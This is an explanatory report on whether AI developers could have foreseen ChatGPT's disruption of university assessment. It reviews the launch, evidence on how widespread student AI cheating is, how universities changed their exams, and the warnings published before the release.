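# Can AI developers foresee the social effects of a release? ChatGPT and university assessment

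## What happened in November 2022, and what would foreseeing it have meant?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers questions in ordinary language and writes almost any kind of text on request, including the essays and take-home problems that universities use to grade students. Within weeks, universities found that such work was no longer reliable evidence of what a student could do. This was a societal effect, meaning a change in how people or institutions behave because many people use a system, rather than a fault in one of the system's answers. Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. How well they choose what to release and when depends partly on whether they can foresee such effects.

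### Models and products

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers run a large neural network, a web of simple calculating units, over an enormous quantity of human writing and adjust the strength of the connections between units each time the network predicts badly. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A model continues with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow, given the statistics of human writing. It continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same operation, although the nursery rhyme states no fact about the world. A model also writes an essay this way. Given a title and an instruction, which can come from someone who knows nothing about the subject,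 it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the essay is complete.

Software around the model does the picking and adding. Shanahan explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that a bare model is a mathematical function and does nothing by itself. To make a chatbot, developers wrap it in an inner loop, which draws one word after another until the reply is complete, and an outer loop, which alternates between the user's messages and the replies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction: the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system is the model plus an interface and other components. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models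 with a chat window, web access and filters.

In the broad sense, a release is when a developer makes a model or product available to people outside the company, whether free, paid or through an API (which lets other companies' software use the model). Bengio and colleagues use "release" only for access to a model alone, and "deployment" for a finished system. The distinction matters for forecasting social effects because a model and the product that makes it popular can arrive many months apart, which is roughly what happened with ChatGPT.

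### The launch

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview" that was free to use during the preview period. The company had built it from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. To make the model conversational, OpenAI had people write sample dialogues, playing both user and assistant, and then rank alternative replies. It used the rankings to steer the model towards replies that people preferred. The launch post also listed known limitations, nearly all of them faults in the model's answers, such as false but plausible statements, long-windedness and a tendency to guess what an ambiguous question meant. OpenAI invited users to report problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful feedback.

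The launch looked modest on the day. VentureBeat covered it as an "early demo", alongside another newly announced model from the GPT-3.5 series. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, which checked the usage figures then circulating, found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

ChatGPT had a million users within five days. AI Impacts could trace that figure only to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Fortune (2022) attributed it to Greg Brockman, the company's president. The figure therefore comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to advertise it, though nobody seems to have offered a strong reason to doubt it. Many news outlets later reported 100 million users within two months, a claim that goes back to the web-traffic firm Similarweb.

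The mobile game Pokémon GO spread considerably faster than ChatGPT, so the popular claim that ChatGPT broke every growth record is wrong. ChatGPT still grew much faster than earlier AI products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records* put the time to a million users at about 24 months for GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, six months for the programming assistant Copilot and two and a half months for the image generator DALL-E 2. The comparison with GPT-3 is somewhat uneven, because OpenAI admitted GPT-3 users in stages, whereas anyone could sign up for ChatGPT at once. But that open access is also part of why ChatGPT grew so quickly. By July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025).

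In *The inside story of ChatGPT*, Kahn (2023) reported that many students used ChatGPT for homework in its first 24 hours. He judged the writing often smooth enough to get by in a high school or even a college course. It came in about a second, he noted, and often required little or no specific knowledge from the user, which mattered most to universities.

### Why an essay counted as evidence

A university cannot directly observe what a student has learned, so it relies on evidence. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2026), guidance from Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, describes assessment in these terms. Some of the evidence comes from supervised work, such as an exam in a hall. Much of it comes from unsupervised assessment, which is graded work that students do out of an examiner's sight, such as essays, problem sets and take-home exams. *Assessment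 Architecture and TEQSA*, from the University of New England in Australia, explains that when a task is supervised, the university checks who is doing the work and what materials that person can reach. It can't check either for an essay written at home.

Universities lean on such work heavily. *The Variety of Assessment Methods in Higher Education* (2024) found coursework in every course it covered, and traditional essays in 86.7% of them. Traditional exams were common but not universal: 15% of History courses and 40% of Music courses had none. (Coursework and unsupervised work are not quite the same thing, since coursework can include an oral presentation, where an examiner sees the student perform.)

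The pandemic had pushed universities further in this direction. When campuses closed in 2020, students sat exams at home instead of in halls. In June 2021 many UK institutions said they did not plan to go back, according to Times Higher Education's *Death of three-hour exam looms as pandemic reshapes assessment* (2021). A later survey, reported in Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*, found that 61 UK universities, 68% of those that answered, supervised none of the online exams that counted towards grades. These universities averaged 246 unsupervised exams each.

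Universities knew that students could always copy or pay somebody to write for them. But students who copied risked getting caught, and a ghostwriter cost money and took days. For most students who did not know the subject, the most practical way to produce a good essay was to learn some of it. The essay worked as evidence because a good one was hard to produce without the knowledge it was supposed to show.

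A good essay is weaker evidence that a student knows the material when students who don't know it can produce one more easily. As an invented example, suppose that 70 students in a class of 100 know the material, and that 80% of them write a good essay, compared with 10% of the other 30. The examiner then receives 56 good essays from students who know the material and 3 from students who don't, so the author of a good essay has a 95% chance of knowing it. If a free tool raises the 10% to 70%, the 3 good essays become 21 and the chance drops to 73%, only slightly above the 70% the examiner could have assumed before reading any essays.

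The result depends on how likely a good essay is from a student who knows the subject, divided by how likely it is from one who doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds (70 to 30) by this ratio gives the odds that the student knows the subject once the examiner has read a good essay. The ratio falls from 8 to about 1.1, and at 1 the essay carries no information. This crude model ignores students who know the material and use the tool anyway, and it treats "good" as all or nothing, but it does show that the damage comes in degrees. If weak students' use of the tool raised their chance of submitting a good essay from 10% to only 40%, a good essay would still mean an 82% chance that the student knew the subject. Someone who knew in advance only that a machine could write a passable essay would not have known where in that range universities would end up.

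### Four parts of foresight

"Did they see it coming?" therefore covers several questions, and a person can do well on one and badly on the rest. Foresight of a societal effect has four parts:

1. knowing that the effect could happen;
2. knowing when;
3. knowing how large it would be;
4. knowing what to do about it.

Suppose a town's water engineer knows that an iron main from the 1920s runs under the high street, and that pipes of that age burst. She can't say whether this one will burst in January or in twelve years, or whether the result will be a wet pavement or a hospital without water for two days. She also may not know what to do, because digging up the street now would use the year's repair budget on a pipe that might have lasted another decade. If it bursts and a reporter asks whether she knew this could happen, she can truthfully say yes, but that answer won't satisfy the people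 whose cellars flooded.

The parts can be separated in other ways too. The engineer could fit a shut-off valve, which helps whenever the pipe fails, so a little of the fourth part is available without the second. How much to spend on the valve depends on the third. The fourth part is arguably knowledge of remedies rather than prediction, but it belongs here because the practical reason for wanting developers to have foresight is that somebody might act on it.

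For ChatGPT, the first part would have been knowing that students could hand in a language model's text as their own and pass. The second would have been knowing that this would happen in the winter of 2022–23, rather than sometime in the 2020s. The third would have been knowing how many students would do it, in how many courses, and how far the value of a grade would fall. The nearest thing to a recorded forecast of scale is a staff betting pool on the first week's user numbers, in which the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. The fourth part has at least two versions, since OpenAI could have delayed the launch or warned universities, while universities could have moved work into exam halls.

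This knowledge could have been spread across different parties without any of them having the whole forecast. OpenAI knew its own release date, for example, and universities knew how much of each degree depended on essays.

### Judging foresight after the event

Readers of documents from 2022 and earlier already know what happened next, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was beforehand. This bias makes passing warnings read like forecasts. In its launch post, for example, OpenAI hoped for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of". The line named no issue and was an ordinary thing for a software company to write in November 2022, but it can sound like a premonition to a reader who knows that students went on to use ChatGPT to write essays.

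Selective quotation also makes past predictions look more accurate than they were. If a risk document lists forty possible harms of language models, unranked, and four come about, later writers will quote those four and rarely mention the other thirty-six. A reader of that list in 2022 would have had little reason to prepare for those four in particular.

Reports from the time partly correct for hindsight, because their writers did not know what came next. Nine days after the launch, Fortune discussed disruption to search engines like Google. The article shows that ChatGPT had several possible effects, and that its effect on university assessment was less obvious then than it looks now, though one article about search doesn't show that nobody was thinking about essays.

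A fair way to test an old warning is to ask what a reader could have done with it in, say, October 2022. Someone who wrote only that something could happen deserves credit for just the first part of foresight. But it would also be a mistake to put every correct warning down to luck, since that would make foresight impossible by definition. Someone who wrote that students would soon hand in machine-written essays in large numbers, and that universities should prepare, deserves real credit even if the date was off by a year.

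The case of ChatGPT and the essay can show in detail who knew what, and the limits of what they knew. It can also refute sweeping claims, such as that developers always anticipate the main effects of their products, or that nobody can ever anticipate any. But one case can't show how often developers foresee the effects of their releases. People study this one because the effect was large and surprising, and they pay much less attention to releases whose effects everyone foresaw or that had no notable effects.

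The case is also unusual in how short the chain of cause and effect was, since ChatGPT could write essays and universities grade them. The effect was visible within weeks, partly because universities mark work on a fixed calendar. Slower changes, such as changes in how much people trust what they read, have a longer chain and no fixed date by which they would be visible. On the first part of foresight, then, this was a comparatively easy test, and a developer that failed it would have trouble with most others. The size of the effect was harder to foresee. Very few products had grown as fast as ChatGPT did, which is also unusual, so a poor guess about scale in 2022 counts for less against the people who made it.

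## How much did ChatGPT disrupt university assessment?

There is strong evidence that by the summer of 2023, ChatGPT could earn a good mark on much of the unsupervised work that universities set, and that examiners rarely noticed. It is much harder to say how many students cheat with it. Large surveys put the clearest kinds of misuse at between one student in twenty and one in eight, but these figures are probably too low for 2026.

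Both facts affect how reliably a grade shows that a student knows the material. In the invented class of 100, suppose one in ten of the 30 students who don't know the material hands in the tool's work and gets a good mark for it. The chance that a student with a good mark knows the material falls from 95% to 91%, which most universities could accept. If half of the 30 do so, it falls to 77%.

### The first months

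ChatGPT caused alarm within a week of its release. On 6 December 2022, The Atlantic published Stephen Marche's essay "The College Essay Is Dead". Later that month, Darren Hick, who taught philosophy at Furman University in South Carolina, described catching a student who had submitted work written by ChatGPT. In early January 2023, New York City blocked ChatGPT on its public schools' networks. By the end of the month, Sciences Po in Paris had banned students from using it in their work without disclosure, and Australia's Group of Eight research universities had announced more pen-and-paper exams.

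Detailed guidance took longer. *The New Calculator?* (2025), a study of students and teachers at two UK universities, reports that one university issued its guidance in March 2023 and the other between August and October, after that summer's exams. The first treated generating all or part of an assignment as misconduct. The second promoted "ethical and transparent" use and offered students a course on it.

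The early bans were a response to what ChatGPT could evidently do. Nobody yet knew how many students were cheating with it, or whether examiners would catch them.

### The Reading experiment

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) addressed the second question by secretly submitting exam answers written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at the University of Reading. In the summer of 2023, the university set up 33 fake student accounts for them, which they used in five modules across all years of the psychology degree. Students already took these exams at home. Some exams required four short answers within two and a half hours, and others required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

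The researchers gave GPT-4 one standard instruction for each type of exam, pasted in the question and submitted the result with almost no editing. They submitted 63 scripts this way, while real students submitted 1,134. The markers did not know about the experiment. They had heard of ChatGPT, which was in the news every day, and their school had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true or whose references did not fit the claims.

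Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts, mentioning AI in only two of those cases, and the other 94% went unqueried. The AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher on average than the students' work. British degree classes are roughly ten marks wide, so the difference was around five marks out of 100. Only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI script in the same module.

GPT-4 did worse in the one final-year module, where its marks fell towards the bottom of the students' range. The researchers submitted only three scripts there, too few to tell whether advanced work was still beyond it.

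This study is the best evidence on how vulnerable unsupervised work was to cheating with AI. It shows what would have happened to a student who knew nothing and made no effort to hide the tool. Real students would presumably be harder to catch, because they can edit the text, add a reference from the lectures and remove anything odd. Some of the 1,134 "real" scripts may have come from ChatGPT, in which case the study understates GPT-4's lead over unaided students. The main reason for caution is that the study covers one subject at one university, and a department that expected cheating and questioned students about their answers might have caught more. The study also can't show how many students were cheating.

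### Surveys and misconduct records

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveys undergraduates every year about their use of AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reports that the share who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in the 2024 survey to 88% a year later. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) puts the share at 94%, based on a poll of 1,054 students in December 2025.

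Most of this use is not obviously cheating. In the latest poll, 61% had asked an AI to explain a concept and 49% had used one to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work. Putting AI text in directly is the closest to what universities feared in December 2022. It is still fairly uncommon, but the share who had done it quadrupled in two years, from 3% in the 2024 survey to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest.

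In the largest survey, Igor Chirikov, a higher-education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues collected answers from more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities in spring 2024. They published the results in *Science* in May 2026. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, reports that about two-thirds of respondents used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users, or about 6% of all respondents, said they had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use the tools more.

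Survey results vary widely with the question asked. *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Paustian and Slinger in which 39% of students admitted using AI to answer exam or quiz questions, while 7% admitted having it write whole assignments. The 7% figure is close to Chirikov's, but the gap between the two suggests that many more students will use AI for a few answers than for a whole assignment.

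Universities have recorded far fewer cases. NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025) reports that the Guardian asked 155 UK universities for their misconduct figures in 2025 and 131 replied. The universities had proved almost 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24. The News International's *Thousands of UK students caught cheating using AI* puts the rate at 5.1 cases per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, and reports that partial figures suggested about 7.5 for 2024–25.

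Ordinary plagiarism fell over the same period. The Guardian's *Revealed* gave 15.2 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 and a projected 8.5 for the following year. The total for both kinds of cheating fell from about 20 cases per 1,000 students to a projected 16. A more likely explanation than a drop in cheating is that some students switched from copying, which leaves a source for an examiner to find, to using AI, which usually leaves none.

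Later figures show a steeper rise at the most selective institutions. Russell Group universities, which are large British research institutions, penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024–25, up from around 700 the year before, according to DESIblitz. Some of this increase surely comes from universities checking more closely. Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities* (2024) found that suspected cases had risen as much as fifteenfold at some institutions, but also that record-keeping was patchy and detection inconsistent.

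### What happened to grades

Grades are a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on students confessing or examiners catching them. The most striking case is a spring 2026 economics course at Brown University on welfare economics and social choice theory. Roberto Serrano had taught the course for nearly two decades and had always held its exams in person. After a gunman killed two Brown students in December 2025, Serrano set a take-home midterm to spare the class the stress of an exam room. Students were not allowed to use books or other help.

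Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that 40 of the 86 students scored a perfect 100. The average was 96, compared with between 65 and 80 in earlier classes, even though Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. When his graders ran the questions through ChatGPT, it gave a convoluted argument for one problem that has a short, elegant proof. They found the same argument in dozens of scripts.

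Serrano then held the final in person. Fifty-nine students sat it and 19 failed. The average was 48.6%, while no earlier final had averaged below 65%. Accounts differ on how many students had dropped the course. Gioino gives 27, of whom 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026), a newsletter that draws on Inside Higher Ed's reporting, gives 18, plus nine who skipped the final. In both accounts 27 students did not take the final, so Gioino's figure probably includes the nine who skipped it.

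The comparison with earlier years has a flaw. Serrano had never had more than 30 students in the course, according to an El País story quoted in Pharyngula's *No! You’re saying students cheat?* (2026), and the story suggested that the new exam format had drawn the rest. Students who sign up for take-home exams may well be weaker, or more willing to cheat, than those who sign up for difficult economics. That could explain part of the collapse in the final, but it can't easily explain the midterm, because a weaker class should have scored below the usual range on a harder exam. Widespread cheating is by far the best explanation, though nobody can tell from these grades exactly how many students cheated, and a course chosen partly for its unsupervised exams is weak evidence about the average course.

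Chirikov looked for the same pattern on a larger scale and found more grade inflation in homework-based writing and coding tasks than in exams taken in person, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees*. If students had been learning more, their exam marks should have risen too. This study seems like better evidence about ordinary courses than Brown, although it can't separate forbidden AI use from use that the teacher allowed.

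### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. HEPI's 94% includes students who asked for an explanation of a concept, which many of their teachers would have encouraged. Rules also differ between universities and even between courses, so the same generated text can be misconduct in one and acceptable in another. Chirikov told Kapoor that his respondents could report forbidden use only if they recognised it as forbidden, which was often difficult. His team asked about cheating indirectly to make honest answers easier, but this method still misses students who didn't understand that they had broken a rule.

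Students also have a reason to hide their cheating. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a pilot study, treated it as an open question whether students would admit cheating in a survey at all. Asking them about their classmates avoids this problem, but they may be guessing. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, reported on a Pew survey of American teenagers in which nearly 60% said that students at their school often used chatbots to cheat, while only 10% said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork.

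Misconduct records, by contrast, undercount cheating because they include only cases a university can prove. If universities across the UK caught AI work at the same rate as Reading's markers, about 6%, the 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24 would imply that roughly 80 students per 1,000, or 8%, cheated. The true number would be lower to the extent that students cheat repeatedly, which gives a university several chances to catch them, and higher because flagged scripts often never become proven cases. Still, this rough estimate is not far from Chirikov's 6% for the same academic year, so fairly widespread cheating is compatible with very few proven cases.

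The data are also dated. Chirikov told Kapoor that his survey already felt as if it came "from a past life". A critique in Times Higher Education (2026) argued that from September 2024, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could do many tasks that teachers had believed safe from AI. The *Science* figure is therefore best read as a low estimate for early 2024. Any figure for late 2026 is an extrapolation. Given the rise in HEPI's figures, a plausible guess is that 10% to 25% of students hand in some substantial piece of AI work against the rules in a given year.

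### Evidence that less has changed

Some studies found little change in the total amount of cheating. Researchers at Stanford University surveyed a handful of American high schools before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that about as many students admitted cheating afterwards as before. Packback's *Generation AI*, a survey of nearly 700 college students in January 2026, found academic dishonesty in line with historical rates. Packback sells teaching software to colleges, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring them about cheating. *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI* (Denkin, 2024) found that teachers at Uppsala University in Sweden didn't think cheating was highly prevalent, though they believed it was increasing.

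There is also evidence that students use AI more sparingly than their teachers fear. In *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, Petrova (2026) reports on college writing classes that permitted AI and taught students how to use it. Most students used it for ideas and research and wrote the essays themselves. This fits HEPI's figures, in which using AI for explanations and summaries is far more common than pasting in its text. Petrova's finding is weaker evidence about students who are behind on their reading the night before a deadline in a course that bans AI.

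These findings are consistent with the Reading result. If the same students cheat as before but use ChatGPT instead of copying, the share who admit cheating stays flat while the share that universities catch falls. Surveys of whether students have ever cheated would also miss a change from one copied paragraph a year to a generated essay every month. The steady rates are still evidence against the idea that ChatGPT led most honest students to start cheating.

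### Effects on learning

A university might worry less about its grades if students who used AI learned more. In experiments, whether they do depends heavily on how the tool behaves.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a second with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot, which Dolan (2026) calls a crutch in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, scored 17% lower than the group that had used only books and notes.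 Students who had used the tutor version scored about the same as that group.

Two papers from June 2026 suggest that students learn less when they use AI. FutureEd describes the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of growing evidence that students skip the mental work that produces learning. In the other paper, on secondary schools in a county of central China, Stromberg, Lei and Wu report a "learning penalty" from AI, according to PPC Land.

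In other trials, AI helped students learn. In a physics course at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material, and in less time. In a randomised trial at a Chilean university, Gallegos concluded that learning gains came more from guidance on how to use a course assistant than from adopting one.

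A tool can therefore help students if it makes them do the thinking, but hurt them if it does the thinking for them. ChatGPT as released in November 2022 would simply answer the question. However, much of this evidence comes from schools and from maths, and a trial that lasts a few weeks can't show how three years of using generated essays affects a student's writing.

### How universities changed assessment

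Individual teachers were the first to change their exams. By October 2024 an anthropology course at Brown had returned to handwritten exams after using online ones, and its professor named ChatGPT as a major reason, according to The Brown Daily Herald (2024). Princeton's economics department now gives only in-person final exams, and take-home exams across the university declined over three successive semesters, according to a student newspaper article reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). In May 2026 Princeton's faculty voted to have exams supervised, Gioino reports, ending a 133-year tradition of trusting students to take them unsupervised. Business schools have revived the oral defence, in which students answer questions about their own work, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

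In the latest HEPI survey, 65% of students said their university had changed its assessments a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier.

Some universities rebuilt their whole assessment system. The University of Sydney divides assessments into "secure" ones, which are supervised and control what students may use, and "open" ones, which allow AI on the reasoning that a university shouldn't ban it where it can't enforce the ban. In 2024, Australia's regulator, TEQSA, asked every higher-education provider for a plan to deal with the risk from generative AI. Its later guidance lets a university secure some assessment in every subject or at chosen points across a degree.

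In November 2026, England's regulator, the Office for Students, published *Making AI work for students* (2026), which drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. It concluded that students could frequently complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge being tested. It said that assessments that prevent AI use would often be the most effective, but that ones that include AI could work if universities designed them carefully. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) noted that the regulator had never before set out approaches in such detail.

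The claim that AI had made coursework "close to impossible" to assess came from one survey respondent, as Rust (2026) pointed out in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*. Press coverage emphasized the phrase, but the regulator's own conclusion was more careful.

Universities that fail to act could face fines, according to a Financial Times story that 凤凰网 reported in Chinese in *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026). The regulator accepted criticism that it had been slow to set clear rules in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Its director of strategy, Josh Fleming, considered AI-text detectors too unreliable to use in disciplinary cases, and praised the University of Bath for a two-track system much like Sydney's. Universities UK, the universities' representative body, replied that many universities had already made major changes and that different subjects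 needed different methods.

More than a year after the Reading experiment, most UK universities were still setting the kind of exam that GPT-4 had passed. In 2024 Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, sent freedom-of-information requests to every UK university. He found that 78% set remote online exams but only 10% used any online supervision, according to 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026). Seventy per cent planned to continue online assessment.

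Part of the reason is cost, though the total is unclear. Scarfe and colleagues note that online exams had saved universities the expense of organising in-person ones for growing numbers of students. Oral exams take even more staff time. A 20-minute oral for each of the 250 students in one Reading module would take an examiner more than 80 hours.

The disruption has also caused problems for students. Exams at home are easier for those whose health makes it hard to come to campus, and a few of HEPI's respondents complained that their university had made assessments harder without offering more support. Several who said they had never used AI to write an assignment, or didn't use it in their work, were anxious about false accusations, and one described avoiding certain words in essays. They have some reason to worry, because Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the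 UK* (2026), which reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, oral questioning and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

The largest loss may be in the range of skills universities can test. Chirikov objects that supervised exams cover only a narrow set of skills, because some abilities develop through long work on a draft or a program. One provost called a return to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). In *Universities and AI* (2026), the physicist who blogs as telescoper takes the opposite view and would not count any unsupervised coursework towards a degree.

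Telescoper's rule would still let teachers set essays as practice, and Serrano has chosen something similar at Brown, where weekly homework will no longer affect grades. Leaving this work ungraded protects the grade but removes the main reason many students had for doing it. A university that wants to certify long research or writing has to watch students do some of it or question them afterwards, and both take a lot of staff time.

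Even in-person exams may not stay secure. An expert warned in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) that a New Zealand case involving glasses with built-in AI was "the tip of the iceberg" and that banning the glasses would not solve the problem.

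## Who saw it coming, and how clearly?

Researchers and teachers had been describing the problem of machine-written essays for years before ChatGPT's launch, but nearly everything universities did about it came afterwards. Many people knew that students could hand in a language model's text as their own, and a few predicted roughly when it would happen. There is no known forecast from before the launch of how many students would do it. OpenAI had a prototype of the most promising remedy but launched ChatGPT without it.

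### The 2016 survey

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when machines would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and 352 answered. One task was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get a high grade. The median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of doing this by 2023, and ChatGPT came out a month before that year began. Alexander checked the whole list in 2023 for *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, so they had no obvious bias in either direction.

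However, Grace got inconsistent answers when she asked the experts about the same thing in different ways. They gave 2020 as the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images of unfamiliar objects, but when asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026, they also said 50%. Their median date for machines outdoing people at all work was 2061 under one wording and 2138 under another. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought about these questions and made up an answer on the spot. The 2023 date for the history essay was therefore probably partly luck, since seven years may have just sounded right for a task of medium difficulty.

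Universities would have learned fairly little even from a perfect answer, because Grace asked when a machine could write a good essay. She didn't ask whether students would have access to it, what an essay would cost them, how many would use it or whether their teachers would notice. All of these affect how much damage a university suffers, and years can pass between the first machine that can do something and the first one that many people use for it. A feasibility forecast gives a rough earliest date for a societal effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be or what anyone should do about it.

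### OpenAI's list of misuses

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Its researchers tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles, of about 500 words each, from articles by human journalists. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. With a deliberately bad model, they were right 88% of the time. The researchers called GPT-3's ability to write several convincing paragraphs "a concerning milestone" and gave six examples of harmful activities that better text generation could help with. "Fraudulent academic essay writing" was the fifth.

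OpenAI's researchers wrote only those four words about cheating. The analysis that follows the list uses a method from computer security, where analysts ask who the attackers are, how skilled they are and what they stand to gain. The researchers had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud, and had asked professional threat analysts about state-sponsored hackers. They found little experimentation since the months after the release of GPT-2, the previous model, and no successful misuse, so they judged that low- and mid-skill attackers were not an immediate threat. Students who cheat on essays are not attackers in this sense, and monitoring those forums would not have found them. The researchers gave much more attention to bias, measuring which gender GPT-3 associated with each of 388 occupations and running further tests on race and religion.

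"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, pointed out that many misuses depended on people who could write good text, and that a model could remove this obstacle. This reasoning would have applied well to essays, because the difficulty of writing good text was also what made an essay good evidence of knowledge. The paper also argued that unreliable output would hold back a disinformation bot, because if 1% of its posts were incoherent, somebody would have to read all of them. Unreliable output is a much smaller obstacle to cheating, since a student needs only one essay and can read it before handing it in. If anyone at OpenAI applied the paper's reasoning to essays in 2020, they don't seem to have published it.

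In OpenAI's defence, the company at first gave only selected users access to GPT-3, partly to limit harmful uses, so mass cheating was not a near-term prospect. The researchers also acknowledged that misuse is hard to anticipate because people use models in ways nobody intended. But a university administrator who read the list in 2020 would have learned only that OpenAI considered cheating possible, since it was one of six unranked possibilities, with no estimate of when it might happen or how widespread it might be.

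### Warnings from academics

Some academics saw the problem before OpenAI did. In January 2020, when GPT-2 was the latest model, one proposed that teachers use text generators in class to stop students from cheating with them. Students would use GPT-2 to turn research notes into a first draft, and teachers would grade them partly on how well they used it. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to universities, published advice for teachers on AI-based writing in May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared.

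*Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)* (Dehouche, 2021) repeated OpenAI's list of misuses, so at least one outsider had noticed the warning. Dehouche, who taught business at Mahidol University in Thailand, used GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a mode that ran on it. The game produced a short academic essay on keiretsu (the groups of allied companies in postwar Japan), a lecture introducing marketing and an opinion piece in the style of the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. A plagiarism checker passed all three as original. The finding was specific and useful because universities relied on such checkers to catch copying. Dehouche wrote that the academic community was already late in responding and called for an urgent update of its concept of plagiarism.

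The same experiment also shows why a reader in 2021 might not have been alarmed. About one sentence in ten was so repetitive or nonsensical that Dehouche had the game generate another. No examiner graded the essay. Dehouche considered its facts accurate, but it states that American firms supplied Japan with weapons during the Korean War. In fact, Japan's boom in those years came from American orders placed with Japanese firms. A marker who knew the subject would probably have noticed the error. Dehouche was also at least as worried about fraudulent research papers as about coursework.

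Paul Fyfe, at North Carolina State University, came closest to testing the idea on students. He told a first-year honours class to "cheat" on their final essay by including text from GPT-2. They then handed in a second version that revealed what the program had written, along with their reflections on the exercise. Later students used GPT-J, a free model that ran in a web browser. According to WAC Clearinghouse's *The Term Paper Turing Test*, many students suspected the assignment would be easy, but most learned a good deal about the limits of the software. What they learned was surely true of GPT-2, but it was a poor guide to the models that followed, since GPT-3 was already about a hundred times larger.

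By September 2022, teachers could see what the newer models wrote. A guide for educators from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2022) printed sample answers comparing Marx with Nietzsche. In one, both men worry about industrial accidents and the spread of disease, which is an odd concern to attribute to Nietzsche. But the answer correctly gives his response to Europe's problems as a "revaluation of all values", and a tired marker would probably have passed it. The guide also suggested classroom uses, such as a story in which the student and the AI write alternate paragraphs.

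The University of Sydney's *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence* gives the bluntest warning. It warns that any student can now generate a coherent essay for free, without hiring a ghostwriter, and that "it is hard to see how the essay could survive". The article is undated, but it almost certainly comes from the months before ChatGPT's launch, because it discusses GPT-3 without mentioning ChatGPT and credits a Twitter thread that the education researcher Mike Sharples started "in May". Readers learn only from an editor's note at the end that GPT-3 wrote nearly all of it, with prompts and minor edits from Danny Liu, a member of staff.

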